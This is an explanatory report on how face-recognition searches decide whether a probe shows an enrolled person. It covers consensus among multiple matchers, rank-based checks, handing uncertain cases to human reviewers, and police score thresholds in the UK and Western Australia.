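The signals that rank wrong identifications well have to be tuned on labelled errors, and thresholds have to suit the picture. Pangelinan and colleagues propose a test called 1-consistency that requires neither. Several separately trained matchers search the same gallery with the same probe, and the system treats the person as enrolled only if every matcher ranks the same name first. The team introduced the rule in June 2026 in a paper listed in CVF's *CVPR 2026 Biometrics Workshop* (2026), the proceedings of a computer vision workshop, and published a larger test in July.

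If $\hat c_m(x)$ is the person whom matcher $m$ ranks first for probe $x$, the rule for $M$ matchers is

$$\text{enrolled if}\quad \hat c_1(x)=\hat c_2(x)=\dots=\hat c_M(x),\qquad\text{otherwise not enrolled.}$$

Unlike mutual information, 1-consistency needs only each matcher's top name, not probabilities, but it ignores how strong each match is. Ten matchers that all rank Adam first with a score of 0.30 count the same as ten that give him 0.80. A single matcher that ranks someone else first also overrides the other nine.

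The rule relies on how far the top candidate leads the others. Suppose that retraining a matcher shifts each candidate's score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01. When King searched a gallery that did not contain him, the top two candidates scored 0.374 and 0.372. With a lead of only 0.002, the top candidate would stay ahead of the second about 56% of the time after retraining, so ten retrained matchers would all rank it first in fewer than one search in a hundred. If King had been enrolled and his own picture had led by 0.20, it would have come first every time.

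### Fixed and re-tuned thresholds

The July test used MORPH mugshots of Black men. The team built nine galleries, of which four had one to four pictures per person and five had 2,500 to 12,500 people. It searched each gallery with probes that were clear, moderately blurred, moderately shrunken, or shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, for a total of 36 combinations. All ten matchers were AdaFace models with the same architecture, training pictures and training objective, and differed only in their random starting weights.

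Pangelinan and colleagues compared the rule with two ways of setting a threshold on one matcher's score. They set the fixed threshold, 0.495, using clear probes and a gallery with two pictures per person. They adjusted the re-tuned threshold for each of the 36 combinations so that the matcher misjudged equal shares of enrolled and unenrolled probes. An investigator could not do this, because it requires knowing which probes are enrolled.

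The re-tuned threshold ranged from 0.296 to 0.519, and most of that variation came from probe quality. Averaged over the nine galleries, the threshold was 0.488 for clear probes and 0.316 for the worst ones. At any one probe quality level, changing the gallery moved the threshold by at most 0.064.

The table gives results for the gallery with one picture per person. "Accepted" means the method treats the probe as enrolled, which is an error if the person is not in the gallery.

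| Probes | Enrolled, accepted by consensus | Enrolled, accepted by re-tuned threshold | Enrolled, accepted by fixed threshold | Unenrolled, accepted by consensus | Unenrolled, accepted by re-tuned threshold | Unenrolled, accepted by fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99.9% | 99.6% | 98.9% | 5.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Moderate blur | 79.2% | 87.5% | 22.6% | 2.4% | 12.2% | 0% |
| Moderately shrunken | 78.1% | 86.6% | 22.8% | 3.6% | 13.7% | 0% |
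| 14 × 14 pixels | 27.7% | 63.2% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 37.7% | 0% |

Low-quality probes lower the right person's score, so at the worst quality the fixed threshold accepted only 0.6% to 1.7% of enrolled probes, depending on the gallery. It made almost no false acceptances, but a system that always returned "not in the gallery" would have done nearly as well overall.

Consensus and the re-tuned threshold had similar overall accuracy on degraded probes, but consensus missed more enrolled people and accepted far fewer strangers. Its accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the re-tuned threshold's in all 27 combinations with degraded probes, and it was the best or joint best method in 25. On clear probes it was 2.5 to 4 points less accurate.

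Pangelinan and colleagues chose the re-tuned threshold to balance the two errors, not to maximise accuracy. They describe it as the best that any threshold could do, which slightly overstates how well consensus compares. For four of the galleries they also report the thresholds with the highest accuracy, and at the worst quality these are 1.3 to 2.2 points more accurate than consensus. All these accuracies assume that half the probes are enrolled.

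The comparison is also between ten matchers and one, because the team applied the thresholds to each matcher separately. A threshold on the average of the ten scores would be a fairer comparison, since averaging usually improves accuracy too. Consensus also accepts fewer probes than the re-tuned threshold, so some of its advantage with unenrolled people comes from being stricter. With a higher threshold, a single matcher could, like consensus, have accepted just 27.7% of the worst enrolled probes. A rough extrapolation from its two published settings, assuming that scores follow bell curves, suggests that it would then have accepted about 4% of unenrolled probes. Consensus accepted 1.9%, which is still better, but the difference is much smaller than the one between 1.9% and 37.7%.

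### How often the agreed name is right

When consensus accepted an enrolled probe, it named the right person 97% to 100% of the time, even for the worst-quality probes. With the re-tuned threshold, this figure fell to between 66% and 84% on those probes. Part of the gap reflects how strict each method is. The fixed threshold was right 100% of the time, but it accepted hardly any of the worst probes.

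The 97% to 100% excludes unenrolled probes, and for those every accepted name is wrong. Across the nine galleries, all ten matchers agreed on a wrong person for about 6% to 8% of clear unenrolled probes and 2% to 3% of the worst ones. (The paper attributes these errors on clear probes to matchers that "happen to disagree", but under its own rule disagreement would have given the right answer.)

The matchers agree on a wrong person more often when the picture is clear, probably because somebody in the gallery always resembles the probe most, and a clear picture lets all ten matchers find that person. In a tiny picture, small differences between the matchers have more influence on the ranking, so they pick different wrong people. All the matchers can therefore return the same wrong name without sharing a defect, if they correctly find the person in the gallery who looks most like the person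 in the probe.

If the ten matchers chose wrong names at random and independently from a gallery of 12,500, they would all agree about once in $10^{37}$ searches. In the test, they agreed on a wrong name in about 6% of searches with clear unenrolled probes, so training the matchers separately does not make their errors independent.

### What agreement and disagreement are worth

In the gallery with one picture per person, agreement was about 18 times as common for enrolled probes as for unenrolled ones when the probe was clear. The ratio was 33 with moderate blur, 22 with moderate shrinking and 15 at the worst quality. The same ratio for the re-tuned threshold fell from about 200 on clear probes to 1.7 on the worst. Agreement is moderately strong evidence whatever the quality of the probe, which is unusual among the signals for face search, but a well-set threshold is much stronger evidence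 on clear probes.

Even a stable ratio has to be combined with the share of searches that are for enrolled people. The table uses the error rates for the same gallery to show how many accepted probes would be of enrolled people.

| Share enrolled | Consensus, worst probes | Re-tuned threshold, worst probes | Consensus, clear probes | Re-tuned threshold, clear probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 63% | 95% | 99.5% |
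| 10% | 62% | 16% | 66% | 96% |
| 1% | 13% | 2% | 15% | 67% |

In 1,000 searches with 14 × 14 pixel probes, 100 of them for enrolled people, the matchers would agree in about 45. Of those, 28 would be for enrolled people, perhaps one of whom would get the wrong name, and 17 would be for people who are not in the gallery. So about 40% of the unanimous names would be wrong. An investigator who had read only that unanimous names were right 97% of the time would badly underestimate that risk.

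Disagreement is much less consistent as evidence. With a clear probe, the matchers disagreed in only about one in a thousand searches for enrolled people, so disagreement is very strong evidence that the person is not in the gallery. At the worst image quality, they disagreed in 72% of searches for enrolled people and 98% of searches for unenrolled people, so disagreement is weak evidence. The rule answers "not enrolled" in both cases. A system that can abstain would do better to accept that answer only when the image is good and abstain when it is poor, perhaps using an image quality score to decide.

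If the system abstained whenever the matchers disagreed, it would make few decisions on very poor pictures. At the worst quality, it would name someone in only 15% of searches if half the probes showed enrolled people, and in fewer than 5% if a tenth did. Those percentages could change with the number of matchers or the amount of disagreement allowed. Pangelinan and colleagues tested these two settings separately and found that adjusting either one to miss fewer people led to more false acceptances, but they have not tested how the two interact.

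### The candidate's other photographs

Another check needs only one matcher, but the gallery must hold several pictures of the top candidate. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* uses the ranks of the candidate's other pictures. If the probe shows the same person, most of them should also rank near the top. If it shows a stranger who happens to share an expression, a beard or the lighting with the top-ranked picture, the others may rank far lower.

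The team trained a classifier, a small neural network, to tell whether the person in a probe was enrolled. They searched with each probe twice, once with four older pictures of that person in the gallery and once with none. After each search, the classifier received the ranks of three other pictures of the person whose picture came first. The person in the probe was enrolled in half the examples, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

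The table shows the classifier's accuracy for Black men in MORPH. The team shrank some probes to 28 × 28 pixels and distorted others to imitate the effect of turbulent air over a long distance.

| Matcher | Clear | Blurred | 28 × 28 pixels | Air turbulence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 93.5% | 70.0% | 54.1% | 80.1% |
| ArcFace | 95.5% | 83.5% | 71.5% | 86.7% |
| AdaFace | 98.1% | 97.5% | 95.7% | 97.5% |
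| TransFace | 97.7% | 97.4% | 93.3% | 97.5% |

Once FaceNet can no longer recognise a degraded face, the ranks are almost arbitrary. In a second collection, AdaFace and TransFace also performed well on faces with sunglasses, with accuracies of 93% to 96%, compared with 73% to 83% for FaceNet and ArcFace. Results for women and white men in MORPH were mostly similar, though AdaFace's accuracy for white women was 86.2% with 28 × 28 pixel probes.

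Accuracy also depends on the number of pictures. In the supplement to *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, accuracy on clear probes with AdaFace fell from 98.1% with three other pictures to 90.9% with one. The method cannot work when the top candidate has just one picture in the gallery, whereas 1-consistency can.

The team reports that an ordinary threshold was right only 71% of the time on clear probes. That comparison probably overstates the rank method's advantage. In Pangelinan and colleagues' test on the same group and collection, thresholds set on clear pictures were right more than 99% of the time. The galleries and models were not identical, but a gap of nearly 30 points must come largely from where the team put the threshold. On LFW, the rank method led a threshold by much less, 97.1% to 94.2%. On a set with profile probes and frontal gallery pictures, it reached 88.7%, practically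 level with the 88.4% of CAFace, a method that combines a person's gallery pictures according to quality.

The rank method also lacks one advantage of consensus. The team trained a separate classifier for each demographic group and each picture condition, so a user would have to know, for example, that a probe was blurred to choose the right one. Mixed defects, like those in security footage, would make that choice harder.

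Such a check might help in cases like that of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested for shoplifting after a face search with a blurry, dark probe. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represents him, reports in *The Computer Got it Wrong* that the search matched the probe to his expired driving licence, not to the most recent picture of him on file. If he had been the man in the probe, the newer picture should probably have ranked high as well. An examiner could have checked its rank, but nobody has published it, so it isn't clear whether the method would have raised a warning.

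### Lookalikes in large galleries

Both checks test whether a candidate's lead persists when the matcher or the gallery picture changes. Such a change may remove a lead that comes from an accident of lighting or of random starting weights, but probably not one that comes from a real resemblance. A wrong match can therefore pass both checks. If the man in the probe is not enrolled but his identical twin is, all ten matchers may well rank the twin first, and the twin's other pictures may rank just behind.

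Twins are not rare. According to Grother, 0.7% of people in the United States are an identical twin and 2.4% are a fraternal twin. *Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change* cites tests between 2011 and 2014 that found commercial matchers could not distinguish identical twins. Matchers are far better now, but independently trained matchers are still most likely to share an error on near-identical faces.

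Pangelinan and colleagues' largest gallery held about 51,000 pictures of 13,000 people. NIST's has about 26 million pictures of 12 million people, and Clearview AI, a company that sells face searches to police, reports having more than 70 billion pictures. Pangelinan and colleagues acknowledge the main worry, which is that a larger gallery makes it more likely that an unenrolled person has one lookalike whom every matcher picks.

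Within the range it tested, the trend went the other way. As the gallery grew from 2,500 to 12,500 people, unanimous wrong names fell from 8.3% to 6.1% of clear unenrolled probes, and from 2.8% to 1.6% of the worst. Extreme value theory offers an explanation. If strangers' scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected lead of the best stranger over the next in a gallery of $N$ people is roughly

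$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\ln N}},$$

which shrinks slowly as $N$ grows. NIST found in searches for unenrolled people that larger galleries tend to produce higher scores, but a higher score does not mean a larger lead. With more strangers close to the top, the matchers have more names to disagree about.

Twins and other near-doubles don't fit that bell curve, and their effect could go unnoticed in a small gallery. As an invented example, if each gallery member had a one in 100 million chance of resembling the person in the probe closely enough to win every vote, about one unenrolled probe in 8,000 would have such a double in a gallery of 12,500. That is far too few to notice beside the 6% of ordinary errors. In a gallery of 12 million, about 11% of unenrolled probes would have one. A flat or falling error rate at 12,500 people is therefore poor evidence about 12 million.

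Consensus also accepts fewer enrolled people in larger galleries. At the worst quality, it accepted 46.3% of enrolled probes with 2,500 people in the gallery and 33.2% with 12,500. If the rate fell another 13 points with each further fivefold increase, it would reach zero before the gallery reached a million people, though the decline would presumably flatten out first. Agreement becomes less useful as galleries grow if enrolled people win unanimous votes less often and near-doubles win them more often.

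The test images probably also made the task easier. The team applied one artificial defect at a time to good mugshots, while security footage combines blur with awkward angles, shadows and hidden features. It degraded only the probes, so the test does not cover cases where the probe and gallery images are both unreadable and a shared defect could lead every matcher to the same wrong person. Bhatta and colleagues found women's true and false matches harder to separate than Black men's, so the July results may not hold for women.

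Using more varied matchers might reduce shared mistakes, but the team has not tested this. Requiring unanimity also means that one weak matcher can cause the system to reject correct matches. If nine matchers always identified the right person and a tenth did so only half the time, the system would accept only half the probes of enrolled people. An ensemble for poor pictures therefore needs matchers that differ from one another and are all accurate on such pictures.

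People may differ from face recognition networks more than the networks differ from one another. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared the similarity ratings of 177 people with those of ten networks. The people and networks broadly agreed on which pairs of pictures of the same person looked most alike, with an average correlation of 0.27, but disagreed markedly about pairs of different people. When ten networks all match a face to the same lookalike, a human reviewer may therefore be a more independent check than an eleventh network, though the reviewer can still be wrong.

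## Do people do better on the cases a machine hands over?

Passing cases to a person reduces errors only if the person gets fewer of those particular cases wrong than the machine would have. Suppose a system defers a share $d$ of its cases. If the machine would have been wrong in a share $m_d$ of them and the reviewers are wrong in a share $h_d$, deferral changes the overall error rate by

$$d\,(h_d-m_d).$$

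The reviewers' average accuracy does not appear in this formula, and it can make deferral look either worse or better than it is. Suppose a machine would be wrong in 1% of all cases and its reviewers in 10%. The machine defers 5% of the cases, of which it would have got 15% wrong. If the reviewers get 10% of the deferred cases wrong, the overall error rate falls from 1% to 0.75%, even though the reviewers are far worse than the machine on average. If the deferred pictures are so blurred that the reviewers get 30% wrong, the overall error rate rises to 1.75%.

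### Predicting the reviewer's errors too

When reviewers can make mistakes, Chow's rule depends on the difference between the machine's probability of error on a case, $p$, and the reviewer's, $h$. A system that defers on uncertainty alone uses only $p$, which in effect treats every case as equally hard for reviewers. Suppose the machine has a 40% chance of error on a blurred face and a 20% chance on a masked one, while a reviewer has a 40% chance on the blurred face and a 5% chance on the masked one. The system would send the blurred face to the reviewer first, which would not reduce the chance of error. Sending the masked face would reduce it by 15 percentage points.

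Learned deferral is meant to estimate both probabilities. The usual method gives a network one extra output, "defer", and trains it on cases for which the reviewers' answers are known, so that it learns where they tend to be right. Those answers take a lot of work to collect. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, report that the learned methods they tested needed 8,000 labelled images per expert on one dataset and 50,000 on another. The network may also need retraining when the experts change.

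Bary and colleagues use conformal prediction to list the plausible answers to each case. Their method accepts the machine's answer if only one is listed, and otherwise picks the expert with the best record of telling the listed answers apart. It needs 840 and 1,500 labels per expert. They report accuracy competitive with learned deferral, though they simulated many of the expert answers. The method would need adapting for face searches, because the plausible answers are people whom the reviewers have probably never compared before. An agency could instead record each reviewer's accuracy by type of case, such as blurred probes or old gallery pictures.

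*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) directly compares learned and uncertainty-based deferral, using networks trained to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, on a collection of 101,442 photographs of the retina. The study measured accuracy on the images that each method kept. For both learned methods, this accuracy rose at first but then fell, after about 15% of images had been deferred with one method and about 40% with the other. One of the two had learned to defer mostly images of diseased eyes, whether or not it would have classified them correctly.

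Most of the uncertainty methods did better. SWAG, which records how a network's weights vary during training and samples several slightly different networks from that variation, did best. It also worked on images with added blur or noise. Dropout, which SER-FIQ and the score uncertainty of Huber and colleagues both use, did worst, and accuracy on the images it kept fell as it deferred more. None of the networks classified pictures from a different type of camera well enough to make a test of deferral meaningful.

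These results favour using uncertainty to predict the machine's errors, but they do not settle whether a system should also model its reviewers. Both learned methods that Wundram and Baumgartner tested apply the same penalty for deferring any image, so their training does not account for where doctors go wrong. The test also does not measure how doctors would have done on the deferred images.

### What people can see in a small face

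If blurred and low-resolution faces are as hard for people as for matchers, an uncertainty signal will send reviewers the cases they can help with least. In *Peepers & Pixels*, Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) showed 320 pairs of pictures to 100 untrained students and university employees. Each pair had one sharp MORPH mugshot and one shrunk until the pupils were between 30 and 5 pixels apart. To imitate the candidates that a search returns, the team chose difficult pairs, either different people with high similarity scores or the same person with low ones.

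People had 15 seconds to answer "yes", "probably yes", "unsure", "probably not" or "no". In the table, a "yes" or "no" counts as 100% certainty, a "probably" as 50% and "unsure" as zero. The last column gives the accuracy of an ArcFace matcher on the same pairs.

| Pixels between pupils | People, same-person pairs | People, different-person pairs | People, all pairs | Certainty | ArcFace, all pairs |
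|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 64.1% | 68.2% | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.3% | 63.5% | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 54.3% | 62.5% | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 44.0% | 57.4% | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 29.0% | 42.7% | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

People's accuracy fell by about 30 points from the largest faces to the smallest, while their certainty fell by less than nine. They also spent less time on the smallest faces, about 4.5 seconds compared with 5.8 for the largest.

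The 35.9% accuracy doesn't show that people did worse than guessing, because "unsure" counts as a wrong answer here. The certainty figures limit how often people can have chosen "unsure". For pairs showing different people at 5 pixels, certainty was 71.6%, so at most 28.4% of answers were "unsure". Since 42.7% were right, at least 28.9% were a wrong "yes" or "probably yes". People gave those answers to 29.0% of the pairs that showed the same person. The likelihood ratio for either answer is therefore at most about 1, so a reviewer's "yes" is no evidence of a match at this resolution. The same calculation gives a ratio between 1.0 and 2.2 at 10 pixels and between 2.0 and 6.0 at 30 pixels.

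People beat the matcher at 5 pixels, as Merino and colleagues point out, but this is a weak argument for deferring such faces to people, partly because the matcher's result is odd. The matcher accepted about two-thirds of the different-person pairs and under a fifth of the same-person pairs, so reversing all its answers would have made it right 73% of the time. In the consensus test by Pangelinan and colleagues, by contrast, a fixed threshold rejected nearly everybody when the probes were tiny, including strangers. Whatever caused the reversal, it is not good evidence that people can read faces that matchers cannot.

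Training does not make up for detail missing from an image. Merino and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Norell and colleagues, in which 17 forensic experts compared studio portraits with surveillance images. The experts' accuracy fell from 94–99% on the best images to 45–54% on the worst.

### Handing over the uncertain pairs

The figures for low-resolution faces are averages over all pairs at each resolution, not just the pairs a matcher would defer. Knoche and Rigoll (2023), in *Tackling Face Verification Edge Cases*, came closer to testing deferral. They took four collections of 6,000 pairs, covering large age gaps, differences in pose, masks and poor image quality, and picked 7,445, mostly ones on which three matchers had low certainty. Sixty people judged these pairs, one person per pair, without seeing the matchers' answers.

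The system kept the matcher's answer if its certainty was above 37%. Below that, it used the person's answer if the person was sufficiently certain and more certain than the matcher. Accuracy rose by 0 to 2.35 percentage points. The table gives five of the twelve results and the net number of corrected pairs, calculated from the accuracies.

| Matcher and type of pair | Matcher alone | With people | Human answers used | Net corrections |
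|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, masks | 73.53% | 75.88% | 1,871 | 141 |
| ProdPoly, poor quality | 86.90% | 88.05% | 605 | 69 |
| ArcFace, poor quality | 93.27% | 93.65% | 257 | 23 |
| FaceTrans, masks | 85.63% | 85.70% | 778 | 4 |
| FaceTrans, age gaps | 94.93% | 94.93% | 187 | 0 |

The largest gain required human answers on 31% of the pairs, or about 13 answers for each net correction. With the FaceTrans matcher on masked faces, each net correction required nearly 200 answers. Knoche and Rigoll found that people were more accurate than the matchers only where the matchers' average certainty was below 10%, so most of the pairs in the pool were not worth handing over. They set the thresholds by trial and error and do not mention separate test data, so the reported gains may be slightly too high. Matchers have improved since 2023, so people have fewer errors to correct, though the remaining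 errors may be of a different kind.

For wrongful arrests, the kind of error people correct matters more than the number they correct. In *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition* (Estévez-Almenzara, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, 2025), two matchers judged 5,460 pairs of faces, and at least one of them was wrong on 363. Three people judged each of those 363 pairs, and the team averaged their answers. In 126 of the pairs, a matcher had accepted two different people as the same person. The human panels repeated only six of those errors, or 4.8%.

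People were much less useful on pairs of pictures showing the same person. The panels got about 30% of these pairs in the sample wrong, mainly ones the matchers had also missed, and did worst where both matchers had missed the match. Disagreement between the matchers was therefore a good reason to ask a person. When both matchers missed a match, the pictures often lacked the information a person would have needed too.

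Estévez-Almenzara and colleagues used this to decide which pairs people should review first. They put disputed pairs first, followed by those with a calibrated score closest to 50%. Reviewing a tenth of all pairs in this order corrected 148 errors, compared with 27 without the ordering, and raised accuracy by about three points from 93.5%. Of the corrected errors, 98 were false matches.

This is the most encouraging result for deferral on faces, but two features of the design favour it. The human panels saw every pair that either matcher got wrong but only 180 of the roughly 5,100 that both got right, so the simulation had to extrapolate how often people would overturn a correct answer. The false matches also included pairs that people perceived as differing in gender expression or ethnic appearance, and people were more certain about those than about pairs who looked alike in both respects.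 The top result from a search of a large gallery is rarely someone so obviously different.

### When averaging with a machine helps

A system can average the person's answer and the machine's instead of choosing between them. Researchers call this fusion. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave several groups of people 20 difficult but reasonably clear pairs of faces. They measured accuracy by AUC, which here is the probability that a same-person pair gets a higher rating than a different-person pair, so guessing would score 0.5.

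Forensic face examiners, who had three months and their own tools, had a median AUC of 0.93. Facial reviewers, who are trained to make faster comparisons, had 0.87, and "super-recognisers", who have unusual natural ability, had 0.83. Fingerprint examiners reached 0.76 and students 0.68. The best of four algorithms, from 2017, scored 0.96. Averaging one examiner's ratings with that algorithm's scores gave a median of 1.0, better than averaging two examiners' ratings. NIST noted at the time that forensic casework did not combine examiners and algorithms in this way.

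Why would adding a less accurate person improve an accurate machine? Suppose the machine's ratings have random errors with standard deviation $\sigma_m$, the person's have $\sigma_h$, and the errors have correlation $r$. The average of the two ratings has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_h^2+2r\,\sigma_m\sigma_h}{4} ,$$

which is lower than the machine's own variance as long as $\sigma_h^2+2r\,\sigma_m\sigma_h<3\sigma_m^2$. If the errors are independent, the person's can be up to 1.73 times as large as the machine's before averaging does harm. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit drops to 1.30 times. A person who is less accurate but makes different mistakes can therefore help, while one who is much less accurate makes the result worse.

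The newer study, *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025), found this pattern in data from 73 people who rated 84 pairs. The machine was a 2015 network with an AUC of 0.947. Averaging a person's ratings with the machine's usually helped if the person's AUC was within 0.092 of the machine's, so even someone with an AUC of 0.855 could contribute. Below that, averaging usually did harm. When the team combined each person with the machine, nearly a quarter of the combinations were less accurate than the machine alone, and the worst had an AUC of 0.874.

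Selective fusion combines a person's rating with the machine's only if the person is accurate enough, and otherwise uses the machine's alone. This raised the average from 0.962 to 0.969. The gain was larger on the 20 pairs from 2018, with 184 people. Combining everyone's ratings with the machine's gave an average of 0.944, below the machine's own 0.958, while selective fusion gave 0.975. The best cut-off for these pairs was 0.188, about twice the earlier one, so an agency could not simply adopt either number. The team also chose each cut-off using the same results it reported, which makes selective fusion look slightly better than it is.

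These experiments differ slightly from deferral because people rated every pair, not just the ones the machine found hard, and were selected by their accuracy on the whole test. A reviewer whose overall accuracy is close to the machine's might still be far worse on blurred faces. The machines are also old. If matchers have improved faster than reviewers since then, fewer people will now be accurate enough to help through plain averaging, though a weighted average could give less accurate people less weight.

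### How the machine's answer influences the reviewer

The fusion experiments combined judgments that people had made on their own, but in practice a reviewer often sees the machine's answer first. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people judged pairs of faces with advice from the FaceNet matcher. In one experiment, 94 people judged 192 pairs, and the advice was right about 93% of the time. The researchers told participants that the advice was 95% accurate in one block and 70% accurate in another, gave no accuracy figure in a third, and showed no advice in a fourth.

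The matcher's advice generally improved people's performance, most when they were given no accuracy figure. But in all three experiments, people often failed to reject wrong advice, and as a group they did no better than the matcher alone, although some individuals did. Showing a similarity rating beside the yes/no answer improved performance slightly and made people more certain, but did not help them reject wrong advice.

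Earlier experiments had similar results. Kokje and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Fysh and Bindemann in which people were more accurate with correct labels than with wrong ones, even after being told to ignore the labels. After a round in which every label was correct, people relied on the labels more and made more errors when wrong ones appeared. Biometric Update's *Research volunteers throw humans under the facial recognition bus* covers a 2020 experiment in which people were more willing to go along with an algorithm than with another person. According to Kokje and colleagues, though, people in that experiment trusted their own judgment most, and the source of the advice did not affect their performance.

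Advice is probably less helpful on deferred cases than in these experiments, because a system defers the cases it is most likely to get wrong. Suppose a reviewer is right 80% of the time without advice, 90% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. If the advice is right in 93% of cases, the reviewer's accuracy rises to about 88%. If it is right in only 60% of the deferred cases, accuracy falls to 78%, slightly worse than with no advice.

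### Lookalikes on a list

All these experiments used pairs, but a police search usually gives the reviewer a ranked list. The software picks candidates who resemble the probe, so the cues that let people dismiss most of the matchers' false matches, such as a different gender or ethnic appearance, are often missing. A long list also gives the reviewer more chances to be wrong. If a reviewer would wrongly accept any one lookalike 5% of the time, and the judgments were independent, the chance of wrongly accepting at least one of 20 would be 64%. Real judgments are not independent, and a reviewer who compares the candidates with one another may be more careful, but the risk still grows with the length of the list.

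A reviewer's race can also affect accuracy. Estévez-Almenzara and colleagues found that white participants were wrong on 10% of pairs of white faces and 45% of pairs of Black faces. Black participants were wrong on 4% of the Black pairs and 55% of the white ones. Asian participants did not show the same advantage with Asian faces. The sample contained unusually many difficult pairs, so the exact rates mean little, but an agency that averages $h$ over all its reviewers and all faces could miss differences of this size.

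The most skilled reviewers may judge faces more like the machine does. A University of Notre Dame study led by Ahmed Abbasi used 329 photographs to compare 4,000 people's judgments of facial similarity with those of commercial and open-source algorithms. According to the university's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* (Lucy Family Institute for Data & Society, 2026), people who were better at recognising faces matched the algorithms' judgments at least 15% more often. That helps when the algorithms are right, but if skilled people also find the same strangers alike, their review is a less independent check than their test scores suggest. The algorithms often disagreed with one another, so the amount of overlap could depend on which one an agency uses.

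### Better review, a better picture or no answer

Trained examiners are the obvious choice for comparing clear pictures of similar-looking people. In the 2018 test, Phillips and colleagues found that examiners mistook different people for the same person with high confidence in only 0.9% of comparisons. But at least one examiner scored below the median student, so an agency should test individuals rather than rely on job titles. It should also test them on the kind of pictures its system hands over, since expert accuracy drops sharply on poor ones.

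Hiding the machine's answer and score is easy, and it works better than telling reviewers to ignore them. The reviewer can record a rating first, and the system can then combine it with the score, as in the fusion experiments. That way the score is still used but doesn't influence the reviewer. Software can't hide everything when reviewers see a candidate list, because being on the list is itself a hint, but it can shuffle the candidates and leave out the scores. An agency could also add faces it knows don't match, to measure how often its reviewers accept them.

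Several independent reviewers help if they are good and make different mistakes. In the 2018 data, averaging the judgments of four examiners gave a median AUC of 1.0, while averaging those of ten students gave 0.88, lower than a typical examiner's score alone. As with matchers, averaging cannot remove an error that all the reviewers share. The reviewers also have to judge separately, because a second reviewer who knows the first one's answer may follow it.

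If the picture has lost the detail that distinguishes two people, a better picture helps far more than further review, which is mostly wasted effort. Another camera may have caught the person from closer, or the original video may be sharper than the compressed copy an investigator received. A more recent gallery picture of the candidate can also help. Software that makes a face look sharper is no substitute, because it has to guess the missing detail.

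If there is no better picture, the system can give no answer at all. Whether that is preferable to review depends on how strong a reviewer's "yes" is as evidence. Let $q$ be the probability that the candidate is the right person, $a$ the chance that a reviewer accepts a right candidate, and $b$ the chance that the reviewer accepts a wrong one. Acting on the "yes" is worthwhile only if

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{a}{b}>\frac{C_{\text{wrong name}}}{C_{\text{missed person}}} .$$

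With the earlier costs of 50 reviews for a wrong name and 10 for a missed person, the right-hand side is 5. If the candidate has a 40% chance of being the right person, the odds are 2 to 3, so the reviewer's likelihood ratio, $a/b$, has to be above 7.5. The untrained people in the experiment by Merino and colleagues reached 6.0 at best with 30 pixels between the pupils and about 1 with 5 pixels. Their "yes" would not justify acting on the name in either case, so the review would only add to the cost. A good examiner with a clearer picture might well exceed 7.5.

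Giving no answer also misses some people who are in the gallery and whom a good reviewer would have found. And it has to mean that investigators receive neither a name nor a candidate list. If they still get the list with a note that the system was unsure, they are back to reviewing it themselves, with the same poor picture.

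## How are scores and human review used in practice?

Police use face recognition both live and after the event. A live system compares passers-by with a watchlist and alerts officers when a score reaches a threshold. A retrospective search compares a picture from an investigation with a large database and returns candidates for someone to review. Official policy usually requires a person to check the result in both cases. An officer who gets a live alert can look at the person, ask questions and see identification, but someone reviewing a retrospective search often has only the picture the software used.

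### Live thresholds in the UK

London's Metropolitan Police has used a score threshold of 0.64 since July 2024, and South Wales Police uses the same figure, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the NEC software behind these systems and found no statistically significant bias at 0.6 or above, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* (2025). At 0.58 and 0.56, false positives increased and performance differed slightly between some groups.

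No law sets these thresholds. South Wales officers can apply to use a lower one if they give "a full rationale", and Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, noted in 2024 that police can lower thresholds without involving a judge.

Essex Police adopted a threshold of 55 in August 2024, with software from a different company, Corsight AI. Each algorithm has its own scale, so even if 55 is read as 0.55, comparing it with London's 0.64 doesn't show which force is stricter. When NPL tested the software used to search the UK's national police database, about a third of searches for people outside the gallery returned a false candidate, even at a threshold of 0.70.

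Essex Police reported that 383,356 scans in its early deployments of live facial recognition produced 61 alerts, one of which was wrong, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025). The force later commissioned two studies of possible bias, which reached different conclusions, and paused its deployments to work on the software and its own procedures.

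### Counting errors in Western Australia

Police in Western Australia ran a trial of live facial recognition from 22 June to 31 October 2026. Their watchlist held about 4,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. Officers had to verify every alert by hand, and a match alone could not justify an arrest.

After three months, the force reported eight incorrect alerts from 905,117 scans (Qazinform, *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*). It expressed this as an error rate of about 0.0009%, but there were only 209 alerts, so 3.8% of them were wrong. Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* gives the final figures from a government release.

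| Period | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong, as share of scans | Wrong, as share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | over 130,000 | 33 | 2 | about 0.0015% | 6.1% |
| First three months | 905,117 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
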